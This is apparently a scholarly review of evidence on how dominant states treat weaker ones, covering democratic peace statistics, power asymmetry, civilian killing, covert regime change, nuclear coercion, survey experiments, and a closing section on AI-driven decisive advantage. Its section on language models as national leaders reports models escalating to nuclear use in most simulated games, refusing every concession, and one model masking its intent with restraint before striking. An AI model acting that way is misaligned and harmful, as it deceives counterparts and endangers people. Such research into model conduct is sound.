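Closely matched cases such as Guatemala and Hungary are rare, and they always differ in some way that could explain the result. Political scientists try to address this problem by comparing thousands of cases. In most of their studies, each observation is a pair of countries in a single year, so France and Germany supply one observation for 1950 and another for 1951. Researchers record whether the two countries threatened or fought each other that year, then estimate how the odds of a clash vary with political systems and relative strength, holding alliances, distance and wealth constant. Few of the pairs include a dominant state, and a pattern among neighbours such as Peru and Ecuador may not hold for a state that can overpower anyone.

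### Peace between democracies

*Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986* (Maoz and Russett, 1993) covers only pairs of states that were neighbours, directly or through a colony, or that included one of five major powers, because other pairs rarely have anything to fight about. The sample contains 36,162 pair-years, each being one pair in one year. About 2% of them contained a militarised dispute, meaning that a government threatened, displayed or used force. No two democracies fought a war with each other during this period.

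They scored each country's political system from −100 to +100 and combined each pair's scores into an index, which is 200 for two perfect democracies and 0 for a perfect democracy facing a complete autocracy. Each point lowered the odds of a dispute by about 0.4%, so two perfect democracies had about 45% of the odds that the mixed pair had. The estimate is imprecise. In a second dataset, on international crises, the effect per point was half as large and could have been due to chance. When they divided countries into democracies and non-democracies instead, the difference was clear in both datasets.

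The main weakness is that the study covers the Cold War, when most democracies were on the same side, and controlling for alliances may not remove all the effects of having a common enemy. Observations of the same pair of states in successive years are also not independent, so the 36,162 observations provide less evidence than that many independent ones would.

Maoz and Russett also tried to separate the effect of norms from that of institutions. When they measured norms by the rarity of political executions, disputes occurred in 2.3% of pair-years with strong norms and weak institutional constraints, but in 5.7% of those with weak norms and strong constraints. This is mildly encouraging for weak countries, because norms are more likely than institutions to survive when war requires little sacrifice. But the pattern reversed when they measured norms by domestic conflict instead and looked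 only at pairs that were not both democratic.

Institutional constraints seemed to stop disputes from growing into wars, but not from starting. They would therefore do little to stop a dominant state from using threats to get its way without fighting.

Later tests have mostly upheld the basic finding. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett (2013), in *The Democratic Peace*, corrected data and methods that critics had used and found that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as democracy spread after 1816. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, found that an unmeasured cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to produce the whole pattern. They calculate that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Their appendix lists one exception,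 in which financial openness could explain the pattern for the 1980s under one definition of democracy.

These findings all concern democracies' dealings with one another. Maoz and Russett report that democracies are about as prone to war overall as other states, which means they readily fight non-democracies. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) found some support for the broader claim that democracy makes a state less warlike, but later studies have found less support for it. A weak dictatorship can therefore expect little protection from the dominant state being a democracy.

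### Regime type as a product of power

Even the peace between democracies might be due to dominant states. McDonald (2015), in *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes*, argues that it results from the settlements great powers imposed after major wars. These settlements created new states, placed countries under the leadership of one great power or another, and influenced their forms of government. McDonald finds that great powers promoted both peace and similar political systems among the countries they led.

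The United States, for example, helped occupy West Germany, supported its new democracy and kept troops there. In a study of pairs of countries, each year of peace between the two democracies then counts as evidence that shared democracy prevents war. If McDonald is right, American power produced both the democracy and the peace. Poland and East Germany, communist states under Soviet leadership, were also at peace with each other.

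McDonald found that, after the First World War, the link between democracy and peace varied greatly from one great-power order to the next and no longer held when he changed the research design. The main weakness of this finding is that there have been very few such orders, and they differed in many ways.

Imai and Lo's result is a problem for a simple version of this argument. To explain the whole pattern, membership in the American-led order would have to be at least 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among other pairs. If 90% of democratic pairs belonged, fewer than 2% of other pairs could have (90 ÷ 47 = 1.9). That is hard to believe, since American allies included dictatorships in Spain, South Korea and much of Latin America. But a large pooled association does not answer McDonald's separate objection that the pattern changes between orders.

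Other work supports the idea that dominant states shape the governments of weaker ones. According to the dissertation *Protection from themselves*, they can bring friendly leaders to power by promising aid if those leaders win office, and can then protect them with more aid and with threats against their opponents.

If powerful states partly determine what regimes weak countries have, the peace between democracies is weaker evidence that becoming a democracy makes a country safe. The dominant state's political system could still matter, because it may influence which governments that state supports. McDonald's argument therefore challenges democratic peace theory more than it supports the claim that all dominant states act alike.

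Gibler and Nieman's *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* similarly found that, after allowing for the way states develop, democracies were no more likely than other regimes to honour their alliance commitments. Alliances formed during conflicts were particularly unreliable. The finding about democracies counts against the view that a dominant democracy could reassure others by treaty more easily than an autocracy could. It may not apply to a dominant state, though, because allies usually need each other and a dominant state may need nobody.

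### Whether lopsided power prevents war

Early statistical studies found war less likely between very unequal states. Balance-of-power theorists expect the opposite, because nobody can check the stronger side. Bremer studied the outbreak of war between all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found it more likely between neighbours, between states without an alliance, and between states of which neither was overwhelmingly stronger. Bremer also ranked the conditions by importance, and the absence of democracy came just ahead of the absence of an overwhelmingly stronger state. The ranking is a rough guide at best, since it depends on how a researcher defines each condition.

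In Maoz and Russett's data on disputes, a pair of states in which one was 100 times as strong as the other had about half the odds of a dispute that an evenly matched pair had. That is close to the difference between two perfect democracies and a mixed pair, so on these figures neither power nor regime type clearly matters more. However, the estimates cover only whether two states clashed, which is a poor measure of how the stronger one treated the weaker.

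Lopsided pairs of states may be peaceful for reasons unrelated to the stronger side's behaviour. Neighbours often become independent at about the same time and with similar resources, so evenly matched pairs are often also new neighbours with unsettled borders. A pair can also be lopsided because one state is very small and has few dealings with anyone.

Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, measured the size of both countries as well as the ratio between them. Larger and more powerful countries have more opportunities and stronger incentives to fight. Judged by the ratio alone, unequal pairs still appeared safer, but when one country gained power, its growth raised the risk of fighting by more than the growing inequality lowered it.

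An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that doubling either country's power raises the odds of conflict by 52%, because a stronger country has more interests and a longer reach, while doubling the ratio of their power lowers the odds by 13%. Either change below doubles the ratio, but the odds fall by 43% if the weaker country loses half its power and rise by 32% if the stronger country doubles its power. A decisive advantage would come from the stronger state's growth, so the fact that most unequal pairs are peaceful is a misleading guide to what would follow.

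Powell (1996) uses a bargaining model to explain why even a very unequal relationship can be either peaceful or dangerous. The risk of war depends on the gap between what each side has and what it would expect to have after a fight. A long-standing inequality tends to look peaceful because the weaker side has already made concessions. A sudden lead creates a gap that the two sides have not yet resolved.

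The statistics can't distinguish a strong state's restraint from a weak state's obedience. If a small country changes its foreign policy because it expects a powerful neighbour to invade, the data record the two as a peaceful pair, just as they would if the neighbour had never troubled it. A threat counts as a dispute only if a government made it openly.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) notes that scholars still disagree about whether equal or unequal power is more likely to lead to disputes, and argues that earlier studies overlooked how a state's strength declines with distance. Accounting for distance could change the results considerably. A country that looks far stronger than a distant opponent on paper may be able to use only a fraction of its forces there, so some pairs that researchers counted as unequal may in practice have been well matched.

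### Killing civilians and replacing governments

Studies of how states behave once a conflict has begun come closer to measuring how they treat others. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied the deliberate killing of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006). Among the states that fought, they found no effect of regime type. Signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions made no difference either, even for democracies. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, when fighting guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims.

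Alexander Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examined wars between states since 1816 and concluded that governments target civilians when they become desperate to win or to save their own soldiers, or when they want to annex land whose people they regard as a threat. Democracies were no less likely to do so. Downes found signs that they were more likely to target civilians in wars of attrition, perhaps because voters wanted fewer losses on their own side.

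These results are among the clearest support for the view that incentives matter more than institutions. Their main weakness is that many wars have poor records of civilian deaths and of whether an army intended them. Both studies also leave out most colonial wars, because the victims did not belong to a recognised state.

Of the two motives that Downes identifies, desperation should fade as a state's lead grows, because a state that can win in days has no need to starve a city into surrender. The wish to clear people off annexed land would remain, and the weaker side would be less able to stop the state from acting on it.

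Studies of war leave out almost all covert action. The data that Maoz and Russett used include an act of force only if it was "explicit, overt, nonaccidental, and government sanctioned". The CIA's hidden part in overthrowing Guatemala's elected president in 1954 does not meet that definition, so a dominant democracy can covertly overthrow another elected government without it counting against the record of peace between democracies.

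*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) counts 64 covert American attempts to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989, compared with six overt ones. A count of wars therefore leaves out much of this intervention. About 40% of the covert attempts brought the American-backed side to power. The United States supported authoritarian forces in most of the covert attempts, and in at least six it tried to replace a democracy with a dictatorship. O'Rourke thinks security interests explain the operations better than a wish to spread democracy does. Because all the operations were American, they can't show whether an autocracy would have attempted more.

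Dov Levin counted 81 attempts by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union and later Russia to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. Together the two powers intervened in about one of every nine competitive national elections. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Levin estimates that their help added about three percentage points to the favoured side's vote on average. Neither total includes interventions that remain secret.

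Countries in the Soviet sphere rarely held competitive elections, so Moscow had fewer to influence, and it controlled who governed there in other ways. The larger American total is therefore not evidence that the democracy interfered more. Both regimes may have wanted friendly governments in weaker countries and used different methods to get them.

### Attacking before a rival grows strong

Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) examined shifts in power among the great powers since the seventeenth century and argued that regime type strongly affects how a leading power responds to a rising one. Only non-democratic leading powers had started preventive wars. Declining democracies had accommodated democratic challengers and formed alliances against authoritarian ones. If the pattern holds, it is strong evidence against the claim that a state's power position alone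 determines its behavior, because strategic fear should have its greatest effect on decisions about preventive war.

Schweller's claim rests on few declining democracies, however, and one of the most important avoided war with the Soviet Union when it expected terrible losses. Jack Levy and other critics point out that democracies outside Schweller's group of cases have acted preventively. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because it feared the effect of Egypt's new Soviet-bloc weapons, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Neither was a declining great power facing an equal, so these cases do not contradict the narrow version of the claim. But a weak country that worries a dominant democracy is in a position much more like Iraq's than a rising great power's.

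In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They compared pairs of countries year by year and found that a state was more likely to do either if the two had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, or if the country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.

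Regime type thus appears in the study's results as a feature of the target. Governments seem to have treated autocracy as a sign that a nuclear programme was dangerous, which fits the concern that democracies may see dictatorships as threats whatever the dictatorships do. The study's chief weakness is that attacks were rare, so much of the evidence concerns attacks that governments only considered. Historians learn of those mainly from the archives of open societies. All three conditions were present in June 2025, long after the study's period, when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

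### Nuclear superiority and concessions

Kroenig (2013) argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that an advantage in nuclear weapons wins a state concessions. In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side runs a risk of nuclear war until one backs down. The side with more weapons has less to lose from such a war, so it can tolerate more risk, and its opponent gives way first. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, finds that the superior side is over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

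Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, find that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by states without nuclear weapons. They argue that a threat works when the state making it could seize what it wants or could punish the other side at little loss to itself, and that nuclear weapons are bad for both purposes. Using them would ruin the territory a state hoped to seize, and a state that used them over a minor dispute would suffer heavily as a result.

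| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2001 | 1918–2001 |
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear states | About 210 military threats by all kinds of states |
| Comparison | Side with more nuclear weapons against side with fewer | Threats by nuclear states against threats by others |
| Success | Achieving one's basic goals in the crisis | Making the other side change the status quo |
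| Result | The superior side wins much more often | Nuclear states do no better |

The two studies reach different results partly because they define success differently. In Kroenig's data, a state that only wants to keep what it has can win a crisis by refusing to back down. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change, which are harder to achieve. Both results could be true if nuclear superiority helps a state hold its position but not take things from others, which is roughly what happened during the American atomic monopoly.

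Results can also depend on how researchers code each crisis. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* questions whether some of the results in Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book depend on which state they label the challenger. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, the challenger could be the Soviet Union, for placing missiles in Cuba, or the United States, for demanding their removal. There have been so few nuclear crises that coding one differently can noticeably change an average.

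Kroenig's sample is especially small. South Asian Voices reports that his 52 observations come from only 20 crises, four of them in South Asia. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, point out that each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, so there are only 26 confrontations. They add that states with nuclear superiority differed from their opponents in so many other ways that comparable cases are scarce, and that the result depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. In their own analysis, an assured ability to retaliate after being attacked was consistently associated with winning.

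That finding is more useful than a warhead count for thinking about a decisive advantage. A state with 5,000 warheads facing one with 300 has superiority, but it could still lose its main cities. In H-Diplo/ISSF's roundtable on Kroenig's book, the strategist Charles Glaser doubts that the ability to do even more damage is worth much when both sides can destroy each other. A decisive advantage would instead remove the other side's ability to retaliate.

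Sechser and Fuhrmann come closest to this situation in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book that considers threats against countries without nuclear weapons. They do not find that these targets give way more often, even though such targets cannot answer in kind. But their explanation for why nuclear threats fail would not apply to a state that could seize territory or disarm an opponent with few losses. Their theory implies that such a state's threats should succeed.

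The rate at which threats succeed may also be a poor measure of power, because strong states can demand more. Suppose a moderately strong state demands fishing rights worth 10, while a much stronger one demands a province worth 60. If each succeeds three times in ten, the stronger state gains an average of 18 per attempt and the other only 3. A researcher who records only whether the target complied will conclude that strength makes no difference.

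States also choose which confrontations to enter, so the stronger side's easiest victories never become crises. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that a state with little at stake or little chance of success will usually concede or drop its demand early. The states that remain as a crisis grows are therefore likely to be similar in capability and commitment, regardless of how much superiority usually helps.

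The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), concludes that when both states had a chance to withdraw, their relative strength beforehand cannot predict who will win. The outcome depends on how they signal their determination during the crisis. This does not apply to surprise threats, because the target has had no chance to withdraw. If Downes and Glaser are right, both sides of the older debate drew conclusions from a sample that left out much of the effect of superiority.

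Researchers still disagree about the value of nuclear superiority. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, notes that statistical studies have produced conflicting results, although most of the older case studies found little benefit in superiority. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, side with the sceptics, arguing that advocates of superiority confuse weapons that can prevent an attack with weapons that can extract concessions. Their argument is about strategy and does not resolve the disagreement over the data.

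### Many observations of very few dominant states

A large dataset can contain little evidence about dominance. Pairing the United States with 190 countries for each of the twenty years after the Cold War gives 3,800 observations but only one dominant state, so no analysis of them can separate the effect of dominance from the effects of other features of the United States, such as its constitution. Monteiro's count of American wars after 1989 has the same limitation.

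Earlier periods include other powerful states, but these had rivals. Between 1945 and 1991, the two superpowers, one democratic and one not, also differed in wealth, geography and the strength of their neighbours. Before 1945, the strongest countries usually had several near-equals. Researchers can add thousands of pairs of ordinary states to their data, but this makes their estimates more precise only for ordinary states.

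The usual index of power, which Maoz and Russett and many others have used, is also a bad guide to which state is dominant. It gives about equal weight to military forces, economic strength and population. By 2007 it ranked China above the United States, although military planners still considered the United States stronger. A state whose lead came from a new technology might barely stand out in the index.

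No country in any of these data sets had a worldwide decisive advantage. The estimates describe how regime type and relative power affected war and intervention when even the strongest state had something to fear from others. We cannot infer from them whether democracies and autocracies would behave more or less alike without that fear.

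## Experiments with voters, individuals and language models

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in historical cases. Most experiments on war are surveys in which researchers describe the same crisis to two groups of people, change one detail for one group, and compare their choices. People are assigned to the groups at random, so a clear difference in their answers can be attributed to the changed detail.

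These surveys mainly test the argument that voters in a democracy hold their leaders back. That argument is weakest if voters object only to their own losses.

### Striking a democracy or an autocracy

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, surveyed about 760 British and 1,270 American adults on whether their country should attack another that was about to build its first nuclear bomb. Some read that the other country was a democracy, and others that it was not. In Britain, about 34% supported attacking the autocracy and 21% the democracy. In the United States, the figures were 53% and 42%.

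Respondents found the democracy less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack. Expectations about the losses from an attack, or its chance of failing, explained little of the difference. This is encouraging for weak democracies, because a moral objection need not fade when an attacker expects few losses. The part of the gap that comes from fear would probably shrink as the attacker's lead grew. But about four in ten Americans supported striking even the democracy, so a president who wanted to attack one would have faced a divided public.

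Tomz and Weeks varied the target's political system, but the claim about dominant states concerns the attacker's. Surveys in China help a little, because they show whether people under an autocracy feel differently about using force. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* describes a large survey experiment in which the Chinese public was as reluctant to attack democracies as Western publics are. Suong, Desposato and Gartzke (2020), in *How ‘Democratic’ is the Democratic Peace?*, surveyed online panels in Brazil and China and got a less clear result. After accounting for whether the United Nations had approved the use of force, they found that Chinese respondents no longer seemed to distinguish between democracies and other countries when judging whether force was justified. In both countries, UN approval affected support more than the target's political system did.

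If the first Chinese result is right, citizens of democracies do not especially respect other democracies. Any difference between the regimes would then have to come from how much leaders must listen to the public, which a survey of the public cannot measure.

Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that the word "democracy" also leads American respondents to picture a mostly white country. They base this on two new survey experiments, an analysis of word use in English texts, and a reanalysis of earlier data. The reluctance to attack democracies was strongest among ethnocentric respondents, those who most favour their own ethnic group. If they are right, a weak democracy in Africa or Asia has less protection than the original figures suggest. Experiments in many other countries have also found this reluctance, but they don't rule out the explanation, because people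 there may also picture a mostly white country.

### Voters and the deaths of foreigners

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested how strongly Americans object to nuclear weapons. Respondents read a story in which terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in a remote laboratory, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to work, about half preferred the nuclear strike. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their military usefulness.

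In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) adapted the American choice of 1945 to a hypothetical war with Iran. They asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill about 100,000 civilians. In this group, 56% chose the nuclear attack. Another group read that conventional bombs would kill the same number of civilians, and 67% of them preferred the bombing to the invasion. Most respondents were therefore willing to kill at least five Iranian civilians for each American soldier saved. Sagan and Valentino restate the main figures in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, part of a published debate with critics.

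A 2022 study by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino added Britain, France and Israel, and indicated that such willingness is not unique to Americans. All four countries are democracies, so the study cannot show whether people under other regimes would be harsher.

Public debate might change these answers. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians* (2019), a blog post by a scholar who repeated the Iran survey, reports that telling respondents about the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians in war, reversed the result for saturation bombing. In a real war, human rights groups and some generals would raise the treaties in public. The original survey left out this possible advantage of democracy, which helps only if the debate takes place before the attack.

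Two studies show when Americans care about foreign lives. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) had Americans compare military strikes that varied at random in civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents favoured the strike that killed fewer civilians even when it was less likely to succeed. They also objected to some weapons more than others when deaths and effectiveness were the same. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected American military deaths rose.

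The studies are compatible if people will accept a lower chance of success to spare foreign civilians, but will not sacrifice many of their own soldiers to do so. A state with an overwhelming lead would put few soldiers at risk, which would remove respondents' main reason for approving of mass killing. But such a lead might also let a state subdue another without killing many people, and deaths are what voters in these surveys objected to. None of the scenarios involves a country disarming a helpless neighbour or replacing its government without bloodshed, so they provide little evidence about whether voters would oppose such actions.

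People in friendly countries may not object much either. NSC 68 predicted that people abroad would condemn an American nuclear attack more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested this in the United States and India by varying which country used nuclear weapons and keeping the rest of the scenario the same. He reports in Lawfare that respondents supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country as much as by their own, and that between 37% and 54% approved when a foreign country carried out the attack. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so they were more like the weak countries a dominant state would face than like a superpower rival. If the finding holds, a dominant state would lose less goodwill among friendly countries by attacking than theories of self-restraint assume.

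### People with power over others

In the dictator game, a laboratory experiment, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say in the matter. If people cared only about their own gain, they would give nothing. The economist Christoph Engel reviewed these experiments in 2011 and found that people gave away about 28% on average. They usually offer more in the ultimatum game, in which the stranger can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Fear of rejection therefore explains some of their generosity, but people also give when the stranger has no power over them.

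This generosity depends on the choices available. The economist John List found in 2007 that far fewer people gave anything when they could also take money from the stranger. A dominant state can always take, so his version of the experiment is the closer comparison. It also shows that a person's record of giving when taking was impossible can be a poor guide to what they do once they can take.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) varied how much power leaders had. Leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, and some options raised the leader's pay while reducing the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. Because the researchers assigned power at random, this is direct evidence that greater power can change behaviour.

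The second study followed 240 people over several rounds. Those who had scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from being corrupted by power. Leaders with both more power and higher testosterone behaved worst. Honesty scores therefore predicted early conduct better than later conduct, which partly supports the view that a state's past is a poor guide to how it would use supremacy. But an honesty test is not a record of past decisions. These leaders also could not lose an election or face a court, so the experiment cannot show whether such institutions would have restrained them.

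### From individuals to governments

Governments differ from the individuals studied in experiments. Their leaders are unusual people who sought and won power, while laboratory volunteers are closer to ordinary citizens. Officials also gather information, argue with one another and have to persuade others to carry out their orders. These steps can stop a rash decision, but they also spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels to blame.

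Groups may behave worse than their members would alone. Psychologists have repeatedly compared individuals with groups in games where each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Groups tend to cooperate less, partly because they trust other groups less and partly because members can present greed as loyalty to their own side. People might therefore be less generous when deciding on behalf of a nation than they are in a dictator game.

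Survey answers have another weakness as evidence about governments, because respondents decide after reading a few paragraphs and their decisions have no consequences. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, accepts that surveys have produced impressive evidence that norms do little to restrain public attitudes, but argues that this research rests on theoretical mistakes that make it harder to understand why states have not used nuclear weapons. Researchers have also found large gaps between public and official views on these weapons, although an early comparison suggested they were similar.

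Public opinion can still influence the people in charge. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British members of parliament and on British and American government employees. When participants read that the public supported a nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons, they were significantly more willing to endorse one. They also changed their estimates of whether a national leader would order the attack.

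This is better evidence of a domestic check than a survey of voters alone, because it connects the public's views to those of officials. But it also shows that this connection can push a government towards an attack. If most voters would rather bomb a city than lose soldiers, a government that listens to them may be more dangerous to a weak enemy than one that doesn't.

### Language models as national leaders

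Language models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, and researchers have begun using them to play national leaders in imaginary crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two earlier studies. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the crisis.

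In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, each between two nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. The program then moved territory towards the side that chose the more extreme action. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, usually against military targets. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

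Payne concludes that the players' characteristics mattered more than their strategic position. Claude escalated as far as threatening to destroy cities when it played Gemini in a crisis over alliances. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the same crisis, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for all 40 turns. The two games had the same rules and forces, so the difference is evidence against the claim that position alone determines conduct, at least for these players.

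Other results in the study favour incentives as an explanation. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline but six of its eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on the study's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. A deadline makes waiting more dangerous for the losing side, so a change in incentives may have greatly changed how the same model behaved. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which the loser's government would be destroyed, so the effect of the deadline itself is uncertain.

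In one of these games, a record of restraint misled an opponent. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint, sometimes after announcing something more violent. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, and a random accident built into the game escalated them into all-out nuclear war. But GPT-5.2 changed course while facing defeat, and a state that is already dominant does not face a comparable emergency.

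The study provides almost no evidence about the effect of regime type, although the two imaginary countries had different political systems. State Alpha had a cautious elected president and 1,944 warheads. State Beta had a risk-taking premier who had risen through a ruling party, 347 warheads and a much larger army. Alpha was also the designated aggressor in every game, so any difference in the two countries' behaviour could have come from elections, weapons, personality or the role of aggressor. Payne reports that each model kept its distinctive style whichever side it played. This suggests that the choice of model mattered more than all the differences between the countries combined, but it does not isolate the effect of the political system.

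Neither country had anything like a decisive advantage. Alpha's larger arsenal gave it only 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power, and Beta could always strike back. The game also ended as soon as one side gained enough territory, so it never showed how a winner would treat a loser who could no longer resist.

Results from language models are also hard to interpret because the models learn from human writing, including many books about the Cold War and power politics. When a model given the role of a declining power generates an argument for acting before that power's position worsens, it may be repeating what realists have written. Its answer is not independent evidence that a real government would act this way.

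### The missing experiment

None of these experiments independently varied the stronger side's regime, the size of its lead and its past record. Bendahan and colleagues varied power but not institutions. The surveys varied the target, the weapon, the expected deaths or the attacker's identity, and in Payne's game regime varied together with several other traits. The experiments provide some evidence about the motives that might restrain a dominant state, but very little about whether a dominant democracy would treat others differently from a dominant autocracy.

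A suitable experiment would use small groups instead of individuals. In half the groups, members would elect a leader and could replace them after every round. In the other half, the leader would need the support of only one or two members. Each group would face a weaker group and could take its money, disarm it or remove its leader. The experimenter would randomly decide whether the stronger group would lose a lot or almost nothing in a fight, and whether the weaker group could later recover and retaliate. Play would continue after the weaker group could no longer resist.

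We could then measure restraint as the share of the disputed money that the stronger group left to the other group. The invented percentages below show what we would expect under different views.

| View | Elected leader, costly fight | Narrowly supported leader, costly fight | Elected leader, cheap fight | Narrowly supported leader, cheap fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only position matters | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
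| Regime matters, but position matters more | 55 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| Voters restrain leaders only when fighting is costly | 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Regime matters only when fighting is cheap | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The past record is harder to vary because an experimenter cannot assign a group's real character at random. Instead, the groups could play several early rounds with occasional chances to take something at little risk. The experimenter would record what they did, then choose at random which groups received an overwhelming lead. If the groups that held back in the early rounds also held back after gaining the lead, their record would have helped predict their behavior. The random choice matters because, in history, the most ambitious states may also be the most likely to become dominant.

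The experiment would have to be large. If the share left to the weaker side typically varied by 25 percentage points from group to group, researchers would need about 200 groups for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two kinds of leadership. They would need about 800 groups, or 4,000 people in groups of five, for the same chance of detecting that this difference was ten points larger when fighting was cheap. Language models could play the same game thousands of times at much lower cost, which would help researchers find flaws in the design before they recruited anyone.

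## What an advantage from advanced AI would change

Every dominant state so far has needed soldiers to fight for it, taxpayers to pay them, and foreigners to trade with. None could be sure its lead would last. Artificial superintelligence might change all of this. Each change would affect what a state could gain by coercing others and how much its leaders still depended on their own citizens.

### How AI might create the lead

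People who expect AI to give one country a decisive advantage usually base their argument on AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the reasoning. Once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, progress depends more on the quality of those systems than on the number of human experts. The country with the best systems then improves them fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. That country can also use the same systems to work on weapons and factories.

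In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. The coalition then left Iraq's government in power, so an easy victory does not always lead to regime change.

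A decisive advantage would have to work against countries with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Delaney is more doubtful, because governments can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks to block cyberattacks, and drones would probably miss some launchers, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation.

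Destroying every warhead in a rival's arsenal would be hard even with very reliable attacks. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is then only about 5%. At 99.9% per warhead, it is still only about 74%. The odds would be better if one method exposed every warhead at once, but a single countermeasure to that method might then protect them all.

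James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, doubted in a 2025 essay for the research organisation RAND that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks rivals could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and Perry World House's argument that adversaries adapt applies here too. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead, and others who point out that armies still have to buy, build and learn to use whatever AI invents. These obstacles matter most if the lead lasts only months, because a leader with several years would have more time to build weapons and replace those that failed.

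Even an imagined lead can be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI, so two rivals may disagree about which of them is ahead. A government that wrongly feared a disarming attack might still strike first in a crisis.

### Stopping others from catching up

The first country to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to stop others from building it. A rival that stole the software could catch up much faster than one that had to develop its own. The earlier calculation about preventive war implies that a state should act on even slight signs of a challenge if it might soon lose its lead and would lose little by attacking.

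Weak countries could look dangerous too. Aschenbrenner worries about North Korea, which the United States believes has a biological weapons programme. He suspects the programme is limited mainly by the country's small number of top scientists, a limit AI could remove. If AI made such weapons easy to design, a dominant state might want to watch laboratories and data centres in every country. Many of the fears that led past states to attack their neighbours would fade as the state's lead grew, but the fear of these weapons might not, so it is the clearest way AI could push a dominant state towards coercion.

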